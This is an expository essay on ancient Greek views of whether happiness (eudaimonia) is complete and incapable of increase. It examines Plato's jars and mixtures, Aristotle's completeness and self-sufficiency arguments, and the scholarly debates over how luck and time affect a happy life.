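# Ancient conceptions of happiness as complete and incapable of increase

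## What the Greeks meant by happiness, and four ways it might increase

English translators usually render the Greek word *eudaimonia* as "happiness". Greek philosophers used it for a life that goes well as a whole, and most of them thought it was everyone's ultimate aim. Several held that it has an upper limit. Epicurus put the limit at the removal of pain, the Stoics put it at virtue, and Aristotle called happiness complete and lacking in nothing. On views like these, more money or pleasure may not make a happy person any happier, and on some of these views, even a longer life may not. Modern utilitarians, by contrast, usually think of well-being as an amount that can always increase.

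The two sides may be talking about different things, so it helps to know what the Greeks meant by happiness and what it would mean for it to increase.

### The end of action

Aristotle, in *Nicomachean Ethics, Book I*, starts from ordinary purposes. People make bridles for the sake of riding, soldiers ride for the sake of the general's strategy, and strategy aims at victory. Each activity has an end (*telos*), the thing people do it for, and the lower ends serve the higher ones. He argues that this chain has to stop somewhere, because if we chose everything for the sake of something else, our desire would be "empty and vain". The end at the top is the chief good. (Every chain could stop without all of them stopping in the same place, and Aristotle does allow for several ends before he settles on one.) Nearly everyone calls the chief good happiness and equates it with living well and doing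 well, but people disagree about what it consists of. Aristotle remarks that the same man will identify happiness with health when he is ill and with wealth when he is poor.

Happiness in this sense is not a feeling. The English word usually refers to a feeling, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Ethical Theory* points to a less common use closer to the Greek. Someone may call a stretch of years happy because their work was going well, even if they were too absorbed in it at the time to notice feeling anything in particular.

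In *The Rich Complexity of Eudaimonism*, Smith (2026) argues that the ancient philosophers who made happiness the highest good shared four commitments, though they disagreed on the details. They held that happiness depends partly on facts about human nature and partly on the person's own beliefs and feelings. They also held that it is stable, so nobody gains it one day and loses it the next, and that people seek it only for its own sake. The first two commitments together mean that happy people must know they are happy, but people can also believe they are happy and be wrong, just as they can be wrong about their health.

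The stability matters most for what follows. "One swallow does not make a summer, nor does one day," Aristotle writes, and a short time does not make a man happy either. His example is Priam, the king of Troy, who prospered for most of his life but fell into disaster in old age. Aristotle thinks no one calls such a man happy. This would be a strange claim if happiness were a mood, since Priam presumably had thousands of good days.

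The Greeks mostly asked what sort of life to lead, and most of these philosophers did not think of happiness as an amount of something. Jeremy Bentham, the English founder of utilitarianism, thought a life was better the more pleasantness it contained, and he measured a pleasure mainly by its intensity and duration, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* summarises his view. Utilitarians then ask everyone to maximise the total across all the people affected. Taylor (1998), in *Eudaimonia*, points out that a philosopher can put happiness first without being a consequentialist, someone who judges actions by their results, because it may be impossible to describe the good life without mentioning moral conduct. If acting justly is part of being happy, it makes little sense to treat justice as a technique for producing happiness.

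Epicurus sought freedom from pain and distress, not the largest total of pleasure, though he can look like an exception because he made pleasure the goal. Suppose he and a maximiser each put down a glass of wine. The maximiser stops because a hangover would hurt and might spoil tomorrow's drinking, leaving less pleasure overall. Epicurus stops because more wine would do nothing to free him from pain and distress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a similar case to show that he was not a common-sense hedonist.

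### Who held what, and what survives

Plato (c. 427–348 BCE) wrote dialogues in which his teacher Socrates usually leads the discussion. In the *Republic*, happiness consists above all in virtue, a kind of order in the soul in which reason rules anger and appetite. Aristotle (384–322 BCE), Plato's pupil, defined happiness as activity of the soul in accordance with virtue over a complete life. He added that it needs some external goods, such as friends and money, which depend partly on luck.

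Epicurus (341–270 BCE) taught that happiness results from the absence of physical pain and mental disturbance (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Epicurus*, 2005). His contemporary Zeno of Citium founded the Stoic school in Athens around 300 BCE, and Cleanthes (died 232 BCE) and Chrysippus (died about 206 BCE) led it after him. The Stoics held that virtue is the only good and is all that happiness requires. They called health a "preferred indifferent", meaning that it is reasonable to choose but adds nothing to happiness.

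The Cyrenaics take their name from Cyrene in North Africa, the home of Socrates' companion Aristippus (born c. 435 BCE). Most of their doctrine probably comes from his grandson, also called Aristippus. Unusually for a Greek school, they separated the end from happiness, according to Diogenes Laertius, who compiled lives of the philosophers in the third century CE (text on Perseus, an online library of classics). For them, the end is the particular pleasure one is having. Happiness is the sum of all such pleasures, past and future included, and people want it only for the sake of those pleasures.

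Scholars disagree about how far this separates the Cyrenaics from other Greek thinkers. O'Keefe (2021), in *Cyrenaics*, holds that they alone among Greek ethical thinkers clearly reject happiness as the highest good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Cyrenaics* makes the milder claim that they gave happiness a derivative value, which is enough to give a person reason to plan ahead. On either reading, their happiness is a sum of pleasures with no obvious maximum, which makes it the closest ancient equivalent to the modern idea of happiness as a quantity.

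The surviving evidence is very uneven. Plato's dialogues and Aristotle's main treatises survive whole, but the dialogues Aristotle wrote for a wider public exist only in fragments. Epicurus wrote a great deal, but all that remains complete is three letters and forty short *Principal Doctrines*, which Diogenes Laertius copied into the last book of his *Lives of Eminent Philosophers*, and a separate collection of sayings. One of the letters, the *Letter to Menoeceus*, is the main source for his ethics, though it is only a few pages long. Even less survives from the early Stoics. Chrysippus wrote more than 150 works, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Stoicism notes that no complete work by any of the school's first three heads survives. The Stoic books that do survive whole date from the Roman Empire, centuries after Zeno.

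None of the Cyrenaics' own writings survive, so readers depend on later reports, some of them by enemies. Colotes, a follower of Epicurus, mocked the Cyrenaic theory of perception by claiming that its adherents never said there was a wall or a horse, only that they themselves were being "walled" or "horsed". This claim was apparently false. Plutarch, who was writing a book against Colotes, corrected it and gave the doctrine in the Cyrenaics' own terms. Most slanders in this literature were never corrected by an opponent of the person who made them. Much of what we know about the Epicureans and the early Stoics also comes from critics such as Cicero and Plutarch, so a startling claim about happiness may rest on a sentence that an opponent chose to quote.

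### Four kinds of increase

Someone who says that happiness cannot increase could be denying any of four things.

Happiness might grow in intensity. A nurse who quite likes her job comes to love it, with the same shifts on the same ward.

Happiness might increase by lasting longer, as when a family stays at the lake for two weeks instead of one and every day is equally pleasant.

Happiness might grow when a person gains further goods. For example, a man with a good marriage and work he enjoys might take up the cello. He then has one more good thing in his life, though the things he already had are no better and last no longer.

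Happiness might also be greater because it belongs to a superior kind of being. A woman and her dog both have a wonderful day at the beach. The dog has everything a dog could want, yet many people would say the woman's day is worth more because she is capable of things the dog is not.

In real cases these overlap (the cello may also make the man's evenings more intense), but a life can also have much more of one and much less of another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a soul waiting in heaven that must choose between eighty years of a fulfilling human life and the life of an oyster, which feels some very faint pleasure and can live as long as you like. If only intensity and duration counted, a long enough oyster life would be the better choice. Some people accept this. Many others do not, and they must think that extra duration cannot make up for a lower kind of life. John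 Stuart Mill's explanation was that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity.

A philosopher can therefore deny one kind of increase and accept another. The Stoics deny that health adds anything to happiness, but this leaves open whether they thought a longer happy life was better than a shorter one. Aristotle holds that happiness lacks nothing but also that it requires a complete life, so he thinks some length of time is necessary.

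The Cyrenaics seem to offer the clearest case. According to Diogenes Laertius, they held that no pleasure is more pleasant than another, which rules out differences in intensity, but each added pleasure still increases the sum. However, he also reports that they ranked bodily pleasures far above mental ones. O'Keefe guesses that they did so because bodily pleasures are generally more vivid and intense. If so, pleasures do differ in intensity. The surviving reports may mix the views of different members of the school, so it would be unwise to treat the Cyrenaics as a clear case.

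Aristotle holds that animals have no happiness at all, rather than a smaller share than humans, but he is less clear about whether a superior kind of being could be happier than a human. He writes that nobody calls an ox or a horse happy, because neither can take part in the activity that happiness consists in. Even a boy is too young, and people who call him happy are congratulating him on his prospects. Aristotle counts happiness among the most godlike things, and Smith notes that he ranks theoretical understanding highest because it comes closest to what a god does. That at least leaves room for a happiness better than the human sort.

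### Level and lifetime total

One more distinction prevents a good deal of confusion. A person's *level* is how well off they are at a given time. Their *lifetime total* is the sum of their well-being over their whole life. Suppose one person lives at a level of 10 for 20 years and another lives at a level of 10 for 40 years. Their totals are:

10 × 20 = 200 and 10 × 40 = 400

The second person has twice the total, and yet was never, in any year, better off than the first person was. (When the level varies, one adds up the years separately instead of multiplying.)

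Now suppose that 10 is a ceiling, a level that nobody can exceed. A life of *T* years can then reach a total of at most 10 × *T*, but this maximum rises with *T*, so a limit on the level does not by itself limit the total. A philosopher who thinks that happiness cannot go above a certain level may still prefer 40 years of it to 20, and one who denies that the longer period is better needs a further argument. Of the four kinds of increase, greater intensity raises the level, and so do further goods if they raise anything. Longer duration raises the total, and a superior kind of being might have a higher ceiling.

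Adding up the happiness in a life is a modern idea, and some modern philosophers object to it. A life that climbs from a level of 5 to 15 can have the same total as one that sinks from 15 to 5, but many people would still prefer the life that climbs.

Aristotle would not give a single good day even a small score, because he thought a day too short for a person to count as happy at all. Smith writes that the ancient eudaimonists thought one day lived in harmony with one's nature better than sixty years of instability or suffering. That describes the Stoics and Epicurus better than Aristotle, who, as Smith concedes, gives time some weight. If the sixty years are bad on balance, adding up the daily scores also ranks the one day higher. But if each day is even slightly good, the total can favor the sixty years. At 0.001 per day, about 21,900 days add up to 21.9, compared with 10 for the one excellent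 day.

These old questions have returned because some philosophers expect minds with vastly longer lives and greater pleasures than ours. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that conscious minds running on computers might live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year, and might feel pleasures that no human brain can produce. They call any being superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being a "super-beneficiary".

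## Plato: pleasure without limit and the tests of the good

Plato's *Gorgias* (translated by Lamb, 1925) contains an early version of the dispute over whether happiness has a limit. Socrates argues with Callicles, an ambitious Athenian who despises self-restraint. Callicles thinks a man should let his desires grow as strong as possible and have the courage and intelligence to satisfy them all. He says most people cannot do this, so they praise moderation to hide their weakness. Socrates asks whether it is then wrong to say that people who want nothing are happy. Callicles says it is, because otherwise "stones and corpses would be extremely happy."

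Socrates answers with two stories about jars. The first is a fable he has heard, in which the foolish spend the afterlife carrying water in a sieve to a leaky jar. The jar stands for their desires, and the sieve for a soul too forgetful to hold anything. This does not persuade Callicles, so Socrates describes two men who own jars of wine, honey, milk and other things. Both must work hard to fill their jars from scarce sources. One man's jars are sound, and once he has filled them he gives them no more thought. The other man's jars leak, so he has to fill them day and night or suffer extreme distress.

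O'Reilly (2019), in *Planning for Pleasure*, argues that Plato changed the story deliberately. The first version portrays the pleasure-seeker as a forgetful fool, and Callicles would hardly recognise himself in that description. The second version gives him a plain choice between full jars and leaking ones.

Callicles chooses the leaking jars. Plato has him say that the man with full jars has no pleasure left and lives like a stone, whereas a pleasant life consists in "the largest possible amount of inflow."

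Socrates measures satisfaction by how full the jars are, and a full jar cannot become fuller, while Callicles measures it by how much is pouring in. Suppose a jar leaks ten litres a day and its owner pours in ten. The level stays the same, but he has poured 3,650 litres after one year and 7,300 after two, and with a bigger hole he could pour more. As O'Reilly puts it, Socrates has a minimising idea of satisfaction, which ends in needing nothing, while Callicles has a maximising one, which requires a person to be as needy as possible.

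Socrates objects that a large inflow needs a large hole for the outflow, so Callicles is recommending the life of a plover, a bird supposed to drink water and then eject it. Socrates then asks whether a man with an itch would be happy if he could scratch it all his life. Callicles says he would, and protests only when Socrates moves on to a sexual example, which Callicles finds shameful.

Socrates' example of the itch is a good objection to judging a life only by how much pleasure flows in, since few people would want to spend their lives scratching. But it does not answer Callicles' remark that a man with full jars lives like a stone, because Socrates has not said what such a man does all day. His image also does not set one limit for everybody. A man with three small jars can be as full as a man with forty large ones, and Socrates does not say which of them is happier.

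### Pleasure and the unlimited

In Plato's *Philebus* (translated by Fowler, 1925), probably one of his last dialogues, Socrates faces a similar opponent with a more abstract theory. Philebus holds that pleasure is the good for every living being. Socrates thinks wisdom, thought and memory are better for any creature capable of them. Philebus soon tires of arguing and leaves a young man, Protarchus, to defend pleasure.

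Socrates sorts everything that exists into classes. The class of the unlimited ("infinite" in Fowler's translation) contains whatever admits of more and less, such as hotter and colder, or quicker and slower. However hot something is, something else could be hotter. A definite quantity is fixed, so equal, double and every other number or measure belong to the class of limit.

A third class contains mixtures, in which a limit gives something unlimited a definite measure. Pitch can go higher or lower, but music needs particular notes at particular intervals, and tightening a string that is already in tune puts it out of tune. Socrates explains health and the seasons in the same way. His fourth class is the cause of such mixtures.

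Socrates then asks Philebus where pleasure and pain belong. Philebus gladly puts them among the things that admit of more. He says pleasure would not be the absolute good if it were not "infinite in number and degree." This covers both more pleasures and more intense ones, so Philebus is praising pleasure because it can always increase.

Socrates replies that pain can also increase without limit, and nobody thinks pain is good, so having no limit cannot be what makes pleasure good.

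Socrates' argument is sound as far as it goes, but Philebus could easily reply that pleasure is good because it is pleasant, and that having no limit makes it the greatest good, just as having no limit makes pain the greatest evil. Both men also assume that whatever admits of more and less has no limit. Yet cold has a limit, at about −273 °C, even though the word "colder" doesn't imply one. Pleasure might have a limit too, and Epicurus later said that it does.

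Socrates makes a better argument later, when he asks where the most intense pleasures occur. The greatest pleasures satisfy the greatest desires, and a man with a fever is thirstier than a healthy man and enjoys his drink more. Anyone who wanted the most intense pleasures would therefore be better off ill. Callicles' leaking jars had the same drawback, since he could increase the inflow only by increasing the need for it.

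Some pleasures escape this criticism. Plato lists the pleasures of beautiful colors, simple geometrical shapes, clear single notes and learning, none of which has to follow a painful craving. These have measure, so Socrates moves them from the unlimited to the class of limit. He argues that just as a little pure white is whiter than a lot of mixed white, a small pleasure free from pain is pleasanter than a large one mixed with pain. Nothing is whiter than pure white, so purity has a maximum. But Socrates only compares a little of the pure with a lot of the mixed, and does not say whether a lot of pure pleasure would be better than a little.

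### The tests of the good

By the time Socrates introduces the unlimited, he has already ruled out pleasure as the good. He recalls hearing, perhaps in a dream, that the good is neither pleasure nor wisdom but some third thing better than both. To test this, he and Protarchus agree that the good is complete (*teleon*, which Fowler translates as "perfect") and sufficient, and that every intelligent being pursues it. If pleasure or wisdom needs anything else, it is not the good.

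In *Plato's Basic Metaphysical Argument against Hedonism and Aristotle's Presentation of It*, Wolfsdorf (2020) guesses that completeness concerns a thing taken by itself, while sufficiency concerns its relation to other things it may depend on. The viola part of a string quartet, for example, can be complete but not sufficient for a performance. The good must be both complete and sufficient, and Wolfsdorf infers that it lacks nothing.

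Socrates tests the life of pleasure first. Protarchus says he would gladly spend his whole life enjoying the greatest pleasures and would need nothing more. Socrates then takes away everything that belongs to the mind. Without knowledge or true opinion, Protarchus would not know that he was enjoying himself. Without memory he could not remember past pleasures, and without the power to calculate he could not expect future ones. Socrates concludes that this would be the life of a mollusc, and Protarchus is left speechless.

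Socrates tests the life of intelligence much more briefly. He describes someone with wisdom, knowledge and a perfect memory of everything, but no pleasure or pain. Protarchus says that neither he nor anyone else would find this life desirable, and Socrates does not dispute this. They agree that everyone would prefer a life that combines pleasure and thought.

When Plato returns to the tests near the end of the dialogue, Socrates puts them as a comparison. Would anyone want wisdom without the slightest pleasure rather than with some, or all pleasures without wisdom rather than with some? The reasoning depends on a general principle:

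If X together with Y is more desirable than X alone, then X is not the good.

Aristotle later reports an argument of this form as Plato's.

*Attitudinal Pleasure in Plato's Philebus* (Sommerville 2019) discusses an objection that several commentators have raised to Socrates' example of the mollusc. The mollusc has the greatest pleasures by stipulation, so Protarchus cannot complain that he would enjoy himself less without a memory. Perhaps he has discovered that thinking is good in its own right, but then it is odd that Socrates mentions only thoughts about one's own pleasures, and never thoughts about mathematics or distant planets.

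Sommerville answers that Protarchus changes his mind about what pleasure is, and now thinks that human pleasure includes an attitude towards a feeling as well as the feeling itself. O'Reilly also thinks the passage is about the nature of pleasure, and reads Socrates as reducing to absurdity the idea that a life could be most pleasant without any thought. If either is right, the mollusc never had the greatest pleasures, and its case does not show that thought improves a life whose pleasure is already perfect.

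A bad example does not refute the principle, but what the principle proves depends on what may count as Y. If Y has to be a different kind of good, the principle shows only that a part is not the whole. Flour needs water to become bread, but this does not mean that there is a largest possible loaf. A life of thought and pleasure could pass the test and still get better by containing more of both or by lasting longer.

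The good cannot increase if nothing that could be improved, even by adding more of the same thing, counts as the good. But perhaps nothing meets this condition. Callicles could accept the principle and conclude that there is no such thing as the good, since he thinks more pleasure would always be better, however much one has had. Protarchus never considers this possibility. He agrees at once that the good is complete, and Socrates gives him no argument for it.

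The text fits the narrower reading better. Socrates and Protarchus test pleasure and thought only by adding one to the other, and never ask whether the combined life would improve with twice as much of each. When they start to make the mixture, Socrates wonders whether it will need "something more and different." He also says that whoever has the good needs nothing further, but a person can need nothing further and still be glad to have more of the same.

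Socrates' account of the mixture gives more support for a limit. He puts the combined life in the same class as health and music, where too much can do harm. He compares himself and Protarchus to wine-pourers with a fountain of honey for pleasure and one of water for wisdom, and he thinks it unsafe to pour in all of both. Wolfsdorf notes that the pleasures he later admits are the pure ones and the necessary ones, such as eating and drinking. An extra pleasure of the wrong sort could therefore make a good life worse. This restricts the intensity of pleasure but implies little about its duration, since what goes into the mixture does not determine how long it should last.

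### The life without pleasure or pain

Plato comes closest to answering Callicles' remark about the stone in his account of a third condition between pleasure and pain. Socrates describes bodily pleasure as a return to the natural state. Thirst, for example, is a painful drying out, and drinking is pleasant because it restores the lost moisture. Socrates then considers a creature undergoing neither process, which must feel neither pleasure nor pain.

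One might object that the body is always changing, as the followers of Heraclitus taught, so no creature is ever in this condition. Socrates replies that we do not notice most changes in our bodies, such as growth, and that only large ones cause pleasure or pain.

Plato's Socrates rejects the opinion that the pleasantest thing of all is to live one's whole life without pain. He compares pleasure, pain and the state of having neither to gold, silver and something that is neither. Just as the third thing cannot become gold, freedom from pain cannot become pleasure. Epicurus later denied that any such middle state exists. The comparison would not refute him, because it assumes that there are three conditions. Socrates' real argument is the theory that pleasure is the restoration of a natural state, and anyone who thinks that being well is pleasant, and not just getting well, can reject it.

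If pleasure is a process of restoration, Callicles also mistakes the means for the end. Plato has Socrates point out that people build ships for the sake of having ships, and that every process of coming to be is for the sake of what results. On that view, people fill a jar in order to have it full. Those who say they would not want to live without hunger and thirst are choosing decay and repair over a life of the purest thought. The man with full jars need not live like a stone, because he can still think.

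Socrates credits this theory to some "clever people", and it is unclear how much of it Plato accepted. According to Sommerville, Dorothea Frede thinks that all pleasure in the *Philebus* is restorative, while Gosling and Taylor think that Plato had no general formula for pleasure.

Socrates suggests that the life of pure thought may be the most divine, since gods are unlikely to feel joy or its opposite, but Protarchus has already said that nobody would choose thought without pleasure. Sommerville discusses several solutions to this conflict. Matthew Evans thinks Protarchus's verdict concerns only lives that humans can live, so the gods' life is better but impossible for us. Gabriela Carone thinks Socrates is denying the gods only the pleasures of restoration. Sommerville agrees with her and adds that a god without bodily feelings could still be pleased that something is so, as the divine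 craftsman in Plato's *Timaeus* is pleased with the world he has made.

The evidence on Evans's proposal is mixed. Protarchus says that neither pleasure alone nor thought alone is desirable "for man or any other living being", which seems to include gods. But when Philebus objects that mind, Socrates' favorite, has failed the test too, Socrates makes an exception for the divine mind. If Evans is right, there is a better life than the best human one, and it contains no pleasure.

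## Aristotle: happiness as complete and self-sufficient

Protarchus did not ask for an argument before agreeing that the good is complete. Aristotle, who spent about twenty years in Plato's school, gave one. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* (Book I, chapter 7, 1097a15–b21), he explains what a complete end is and argues that happiness is the only fully complete one. Many readers take one sentence in this passage, about counting goods, to mean that nothing could make happiness more desirable. Others take it to mean almost the opposite. Three chapters later, Aristotle writes that great good fortune makes a happy life happier.

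### The argument of Book I

For "complete" (*teleion*, from *telos*), Ross's translation of Aristotle has "final". The argument goes like this:

1. In any activity, the good is whatever people do the rest of it for, such as health in medicine or victory in strategy.
2. If everything we do has one end, that end is the good we can achieve by acting. If there are several such ends, they are the goods we can achieve.
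3. There are several ends, and we choose some of them, such as wealth and flutes, for the sake of something else. So not all ends are complete.
4. The chief good is complete. If only one end is complete, it is the one we are looking for, and if several are, we are looking for the most complete.
5. An end worth pursuing for itself is more complete than one worth pursuing for something else. An end we never choose for anything else is more complete than one we choose both for itself and for something else. An end is complete without qualification if we always choose it for itself and never for anything else.
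6. Happiness is like this. We would choose honor, pleasure, reason and the virtues even if nothing came of them, but we also choose them because we think they will make us happy. Nobody chooses happiness in order to get honor or pleasure.
7. The complete good also seems to be self-sufficient, which means that by itself it makes a life "desirable and lacking in nothing."
8. Happiness is self-sufficient.
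9. Happiness is also the most desirable of all things, "without being counted as one good thing among others."
10. So happiness is complete and self-sufficient, and it is the end of action.

In steps 1 to 6, whether an end is complete depends on what people want it for, not on its amount. A girl practises scales to play the piano, and she plays both for its own sake and to earn money at weddings. Playing is therefore more complete than practising, and anything she did purely for itself would be more complete than either, though it might be small and over in ten minutes. Even Bentham, who thought more pleasure always made a life better, could have accepted nearly all of this. A few pages earlier, Aristotle himself writes that the good of a city is "greater and more complete" than the good of one man, even if the two are the same good.

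Any limit must therefore come from the later steps. Self-sufficiency might supply one, because a life that lacks nothing seems to leave no room for improvement. Aristotle means enough for a man together with his parents, children, wife, friends and fellow citizens, not just enough for a man living alone, because human beings are social by nature. He adds that the list has to stop somewhere, since friends have friends of their own, but he postpones the question of where.

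St. George Stock, a translator for the Oxford *Works of Aristotle* (1915), distinguished the two terms by saying that people desire nothing *beyond* a complete good and nothing *beside* a self-sufficient one. "Nothing" can hardly be meant literally, since, as Gasser-Wingate points out in *Aristotle on Self-Sufficiency, External Goods, and Contemplation*, Aristotle does not expect a happy person to have every possible pleasure or every sort of honor. Kenny (1992) also denies that a life lacking in nothing must contain everything. Lear (2004), in *Happy Lives and the Highest Good*, takes Aristotle to mean that such a life lacks nothing it needs in order to be happy. On this reading, a happy person might still want other things, such as a bigger house.

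Gasser-Wingate notes that a life can lack nothing either by having many needs and meeting them all or by having very few needs. In terms of Socrates' jars, the first life has forty full jars and the second has three. Aristotle usually has the well-supplied life in mind. He thinks a man cannot be munificent without spending large sums, and that greater and nobler deeds take more equipment. He praises an activity for needing little only in the last book.

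### Counting happiness among other goods

Scholars disagree most about step 9. Aristotle explains that if we did count happiness as one good among others, even the smallest extra good would make it more desirable, because more good is always preferable to less. Ross's English ("if it were so counted") implies that we cannot count happiness this way, so nothing can make it more desirable. The Greek is less definite because Aristotle uses participles, with no word for "if". Literally, he says that happiness is most desirable "not counted together" with other things, and that "counted together" it is clearly more desirable with even the least of goods, so he might be describing something impossible or something that happens every day.

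Ackrill (1980), in *Aristotle on Eudaimonia*, holds that happiness consists of activities that are ends in themselves and includes all such ends, so nobody can add an intrinsic good (something worth having for itself) to it. Kraut (2021), in *Aristotle on the Human Good*, first published in 1989, argues that happiness is a single type of good, the excellent activity of the rational soul. He and Heinaman (1988), in *Eudaimonia and Self-sufficiency in the Nicomachean Ethics*, think Aristotle is only saying that happiness is better than any other single good, and that happiness together with another good would be better still.

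Suppose that Nicias is happy and has five good friends, and a neighbor becomes the sixth. Let his virtuous activity have a value of 100 and the new friend a value of 1. For Kraut and Heinaman, happiness has a value of 100, and happiness together with the friend has a value of 101. On their reading, Aristotle means that happiness would be the better choice if Nicias had to choose between it and the friend, because 100 is greater than 1. For Ackrill, friendship is already part of happiness, so adding the friend's value to the value of happiness counts friendship twice.

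It is harder to say what Ackrill's view implies about Nicias himself. If happiness includes every good thing a person could possibly have, nobody has ever been happy. Nicias was not happy with five friends and is not happy with six, because he could have a seventh. If it includes every *kind* of intrinsic good, Nicias was happy all along and now has more of one kind. In that case nothing outside happiness can be added to it, but it can still increase when a person gains more of the goods it already includes, so Nicias may well be happier than he was last year.

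Ackrill has some good evidence. His view explains how people can want something both for itself and for the sake of happiness, as step 6 requires. A woman on holiday, for example, swims because she likes swimming and because it is part of a good holiday. He also cites the *Eudemian Ethics*, Aristotle's other main treatise on the subject, where Aristotle defines happiness as the activity of a complete life in accordance with complete virtue and explains that complete virtue is a whole made up of the individual virtues.

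Soon after the disputed sentence, Aristotle says in his definition of happiness that if there are several virtues, happiness is activity "in accordance with the best and most complete." This seems to single out one virtue, which can support Kraut and Heinaman's reading, but Ackrill thinks the argument only entitles Aristotle to say "in accordance with all of them." Aristotle also describes the remaining goods as conditions of happiness or as useful instruments. An instrument can be necessary for an activity without being part of it, as a violin is for a violinist's playing.

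A passage in Book 10 is harder for them to explain. Eudoxus, a mathematician who held that pleasure is the good, had argued that adding pleasure to a just action makes it more desirable, and that only the good can increase the good. Aristotle replies that this shows only that pleasure is *a* good, since any good is more desirable with another good than alone. He adds that Plato used the same kind of argument to show that pleasure is not the good, because nothing added to the good can make it more desirable.

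Aristotle then seems to accept Plato's test. He writes that nothing else can be the good if it becomes more desirable when something good in itself is added to it, and that "it is something of this sort that we are looking for." If happiness plus a friend is better than happiness alone, and the friend is good in himself, then happiness fails the test. Someone who agrees with Kraut could reply that Aristotle is only using Eudoxus's own argument against him, but this does not fit the quoted remark, in which Aristotle is still looking for a good that passes.

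The *Topics*, Aristotle's handbook on argument, contains a better reply. He says there that more goods are better than fewer, except when people want one of them for the sake of another. For example, recovering your health and being healthy are together no better than being healthy alone. So if Nicias wants friends only as a means to happiness, a sixth friend adds nothing to it. But most people also want friends for their own sake, and Aristotle's example does not cover such goods.

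The strongest support for Ackrill comes from the *Magna Moralia*, a shorter treatise that covers much the same ground and that Aristotle may not have written. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Ethics*, some scholars think it records his earliest lectures on ethics, while others think someone compiled it after his death. Its author thinks it would be absurd to count the best good along with the others when we look for it. Happiness consists of many goods, so if we compared it with them and judged it the best, it would be better than itself. Lear accepts that happiness is a set of goods in this work. But the author also considers comparing happiness with goods "which are not contained in it," so even he seems to leave some goods out, and he never says whether adding one of them would make happiness better.

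Lear explains the disputed sentence differently. She holds that Aristotle does not rank happiness with other goods because it is the standard by which we rank them, just as judges at a dog show do not enter the breed standard in the competition. Broadie (1991), in *Ethics with Aristotle*, similarly holds that happiness belongs to a different category from the goods it completes, and compares it to the point that completes a line. The comparison helps because the end-point is not another piece of the line. But short lines also have end-points, so a line that is complete in this sense could have been longer.

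Hardie, in *The Final Good in Aristotle's Ethics*, thinks that considerations like step 9 should have led Aristotle to define happiness as a comprehensive plan for satisfying all one's desires in an orderly way. In his view, Aristotle was "fumbling" for that idea but gave a different definition. This seems about right. Aristotle wants happiness to be both a good that nothing could improve and a particular kind of activity, and he never fully explains how it can be both. But even if Ackrill is right, one happy person could be happier than another.

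### How luck makes a life happier

Aristotle compares happy lives in the tenth chapter of Book 1, starting from a saying of Solon, the Athenian lawgiver, that we should look to the end before calling anyone happy. Aristotle thinks it absurd to say that people become happy by dying, especially if happiness is an activity. Perhaps Solon meant that we can only be sure of a man's happiness once he is beyond misfortune. But then we could never truthfully call a happy man happy while he was happy, which is also odd. And if we followed his luck, we would have to call him happy and miserable by turns, as if he were a chameleon.

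Aristotle holds that virtuous activity decides whether someone is happy, and that nothing else in human life is so lasting. Small pieces of good or bad luck make no difference, but many great successes make a life happier, because they add beauty to it and a good person uses them nobly. Great disasters damage happiness because they bring pain and prevent many activities. Even then, a good man makes the best of things, as a good shoemaker makes the best shoes he can from the leather he has. He never becomes miserable, because he never does anything hateful, but he will not be blessed if he has the luck of Priam. After disasters like that, he can recover his happiness only over a long time and through great achievements.

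Aristotle therefore allows for a middle condition, in which a person is neither happy nor miserable. Happiness begins somewhere above it, and some happy lives are happier than others.

Translators use "happier" here for a form of *makarios*, "blessed", so Aristotle might mean that luck makes happy people more blessed without making them happier. However, he often pairs the two words, as when he writes two chapters later in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that people call the gods "blessed and happy." In Book III he uses the ordinary comparative of "happy" when he says that the happier a brave man is, the more the thought of death will pain him. And if a blessed life is better than a merely happy one, a happy life can still improve.

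Aristotle holds that happiness is virtuous activity, but he thinks luck still affects it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of his view, someone who is poor, friendless and weak has few opportunities to act well, and what little he can do will not amount to much. Gasser-Wingate distinguishes two ways in which external goods help. Some make an activity possible, as wool makes weaving possible. Others improve it, as a shuttle does, though a weaver could manage without one. Similarly, a soldier can show courage against a feeble enemy, but he shows it better alongside steady comrades and against a worthy opponent.

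John Cooper disagrees about the second kind. He thinks these goods are valuable only because they allow a person to go on acting virtuously. Gasser-Wingate answers with Aristotle's shoemaker, who makes the best shoes he can from bad leather. He would have made better shoes from good leather, and a good act can likewise turn out worse for lack of means. I.10 supports Gasser-Wingate, since Aristotle says there that great success makes a life happier at least partly because the person uses it nobly.

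External goods can also get in the way. In Book VII Aristotle writes that no activity is complete if it is impeded, and that a happy man therefore needs goods of fortune, but he adds that too much good fortune is itself an impediment. A man with no money can hardly be generous, and a moderate fortune lets him pay a friend's ransom, but a man with ten estates may spend his days managing them. Gasser-Wingate notes that Aristotle also connects great wealth with arrogance in the *Politics*.

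Aristotle says the same about friends. A sixth friend may make Nicias happier, and not just better supplied with friends, if the two of them do fine things together that Nicias could not do alone. A sixtieth would probably be a hindrance. So Aristotle sets an upper limit on the things a happy person uses, but he does not say how good the activity itself can become when the person has exactly the right amount of them.

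### A complete life

Happiness also needs time. In I.10 Aristotle suggests calling a man happy if he is active in accordance with complete virtue and has enough external goods, "not for some random period but throughout a complete life." He does not say how long a complete life is. The *Magna Moralia* says that a complete period is as long as a man lives, and that people are right to judge a happy man by the longest time of his life. By that measure a man who dies at forty has had a complete period, but he has not if Aristotle means a normal human span.

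In Book X, chapter 4, by contrast, Aristotle compares pleasure to seeing, which is complete at any moment because nothing that happens later will finish it. The building of a temple is incomplete while the masons are still fitting the stones together or cutting grooves in the columns, because it lacks something that only later work will supply. A pleasure never lacks anything in this way, so it does not become more complete by lasting longer.

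Pleasures can still be unequal. Aristotle rejects the argument, found in the *Philebus*, that pleasure must be indefinite because it admits of more and less. He replies that health is definite even though it too admits of more and less. He is right, since a doctor can say exactly what health is even though one patient can be healthier than another. The same point applies to happiness.

In the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle groups being happy with seeing, as an activity that is complete at every moment. A man is happy and has been happy at the same time, whereas someone who is building a house has not yet built it. This seems to conflict with his view that happiness takes a lifetime. He may mean that the activity is complete whenever someone engages in it, but that we call a *person* happy only if the activity goes on long enough and disaster does not end it.

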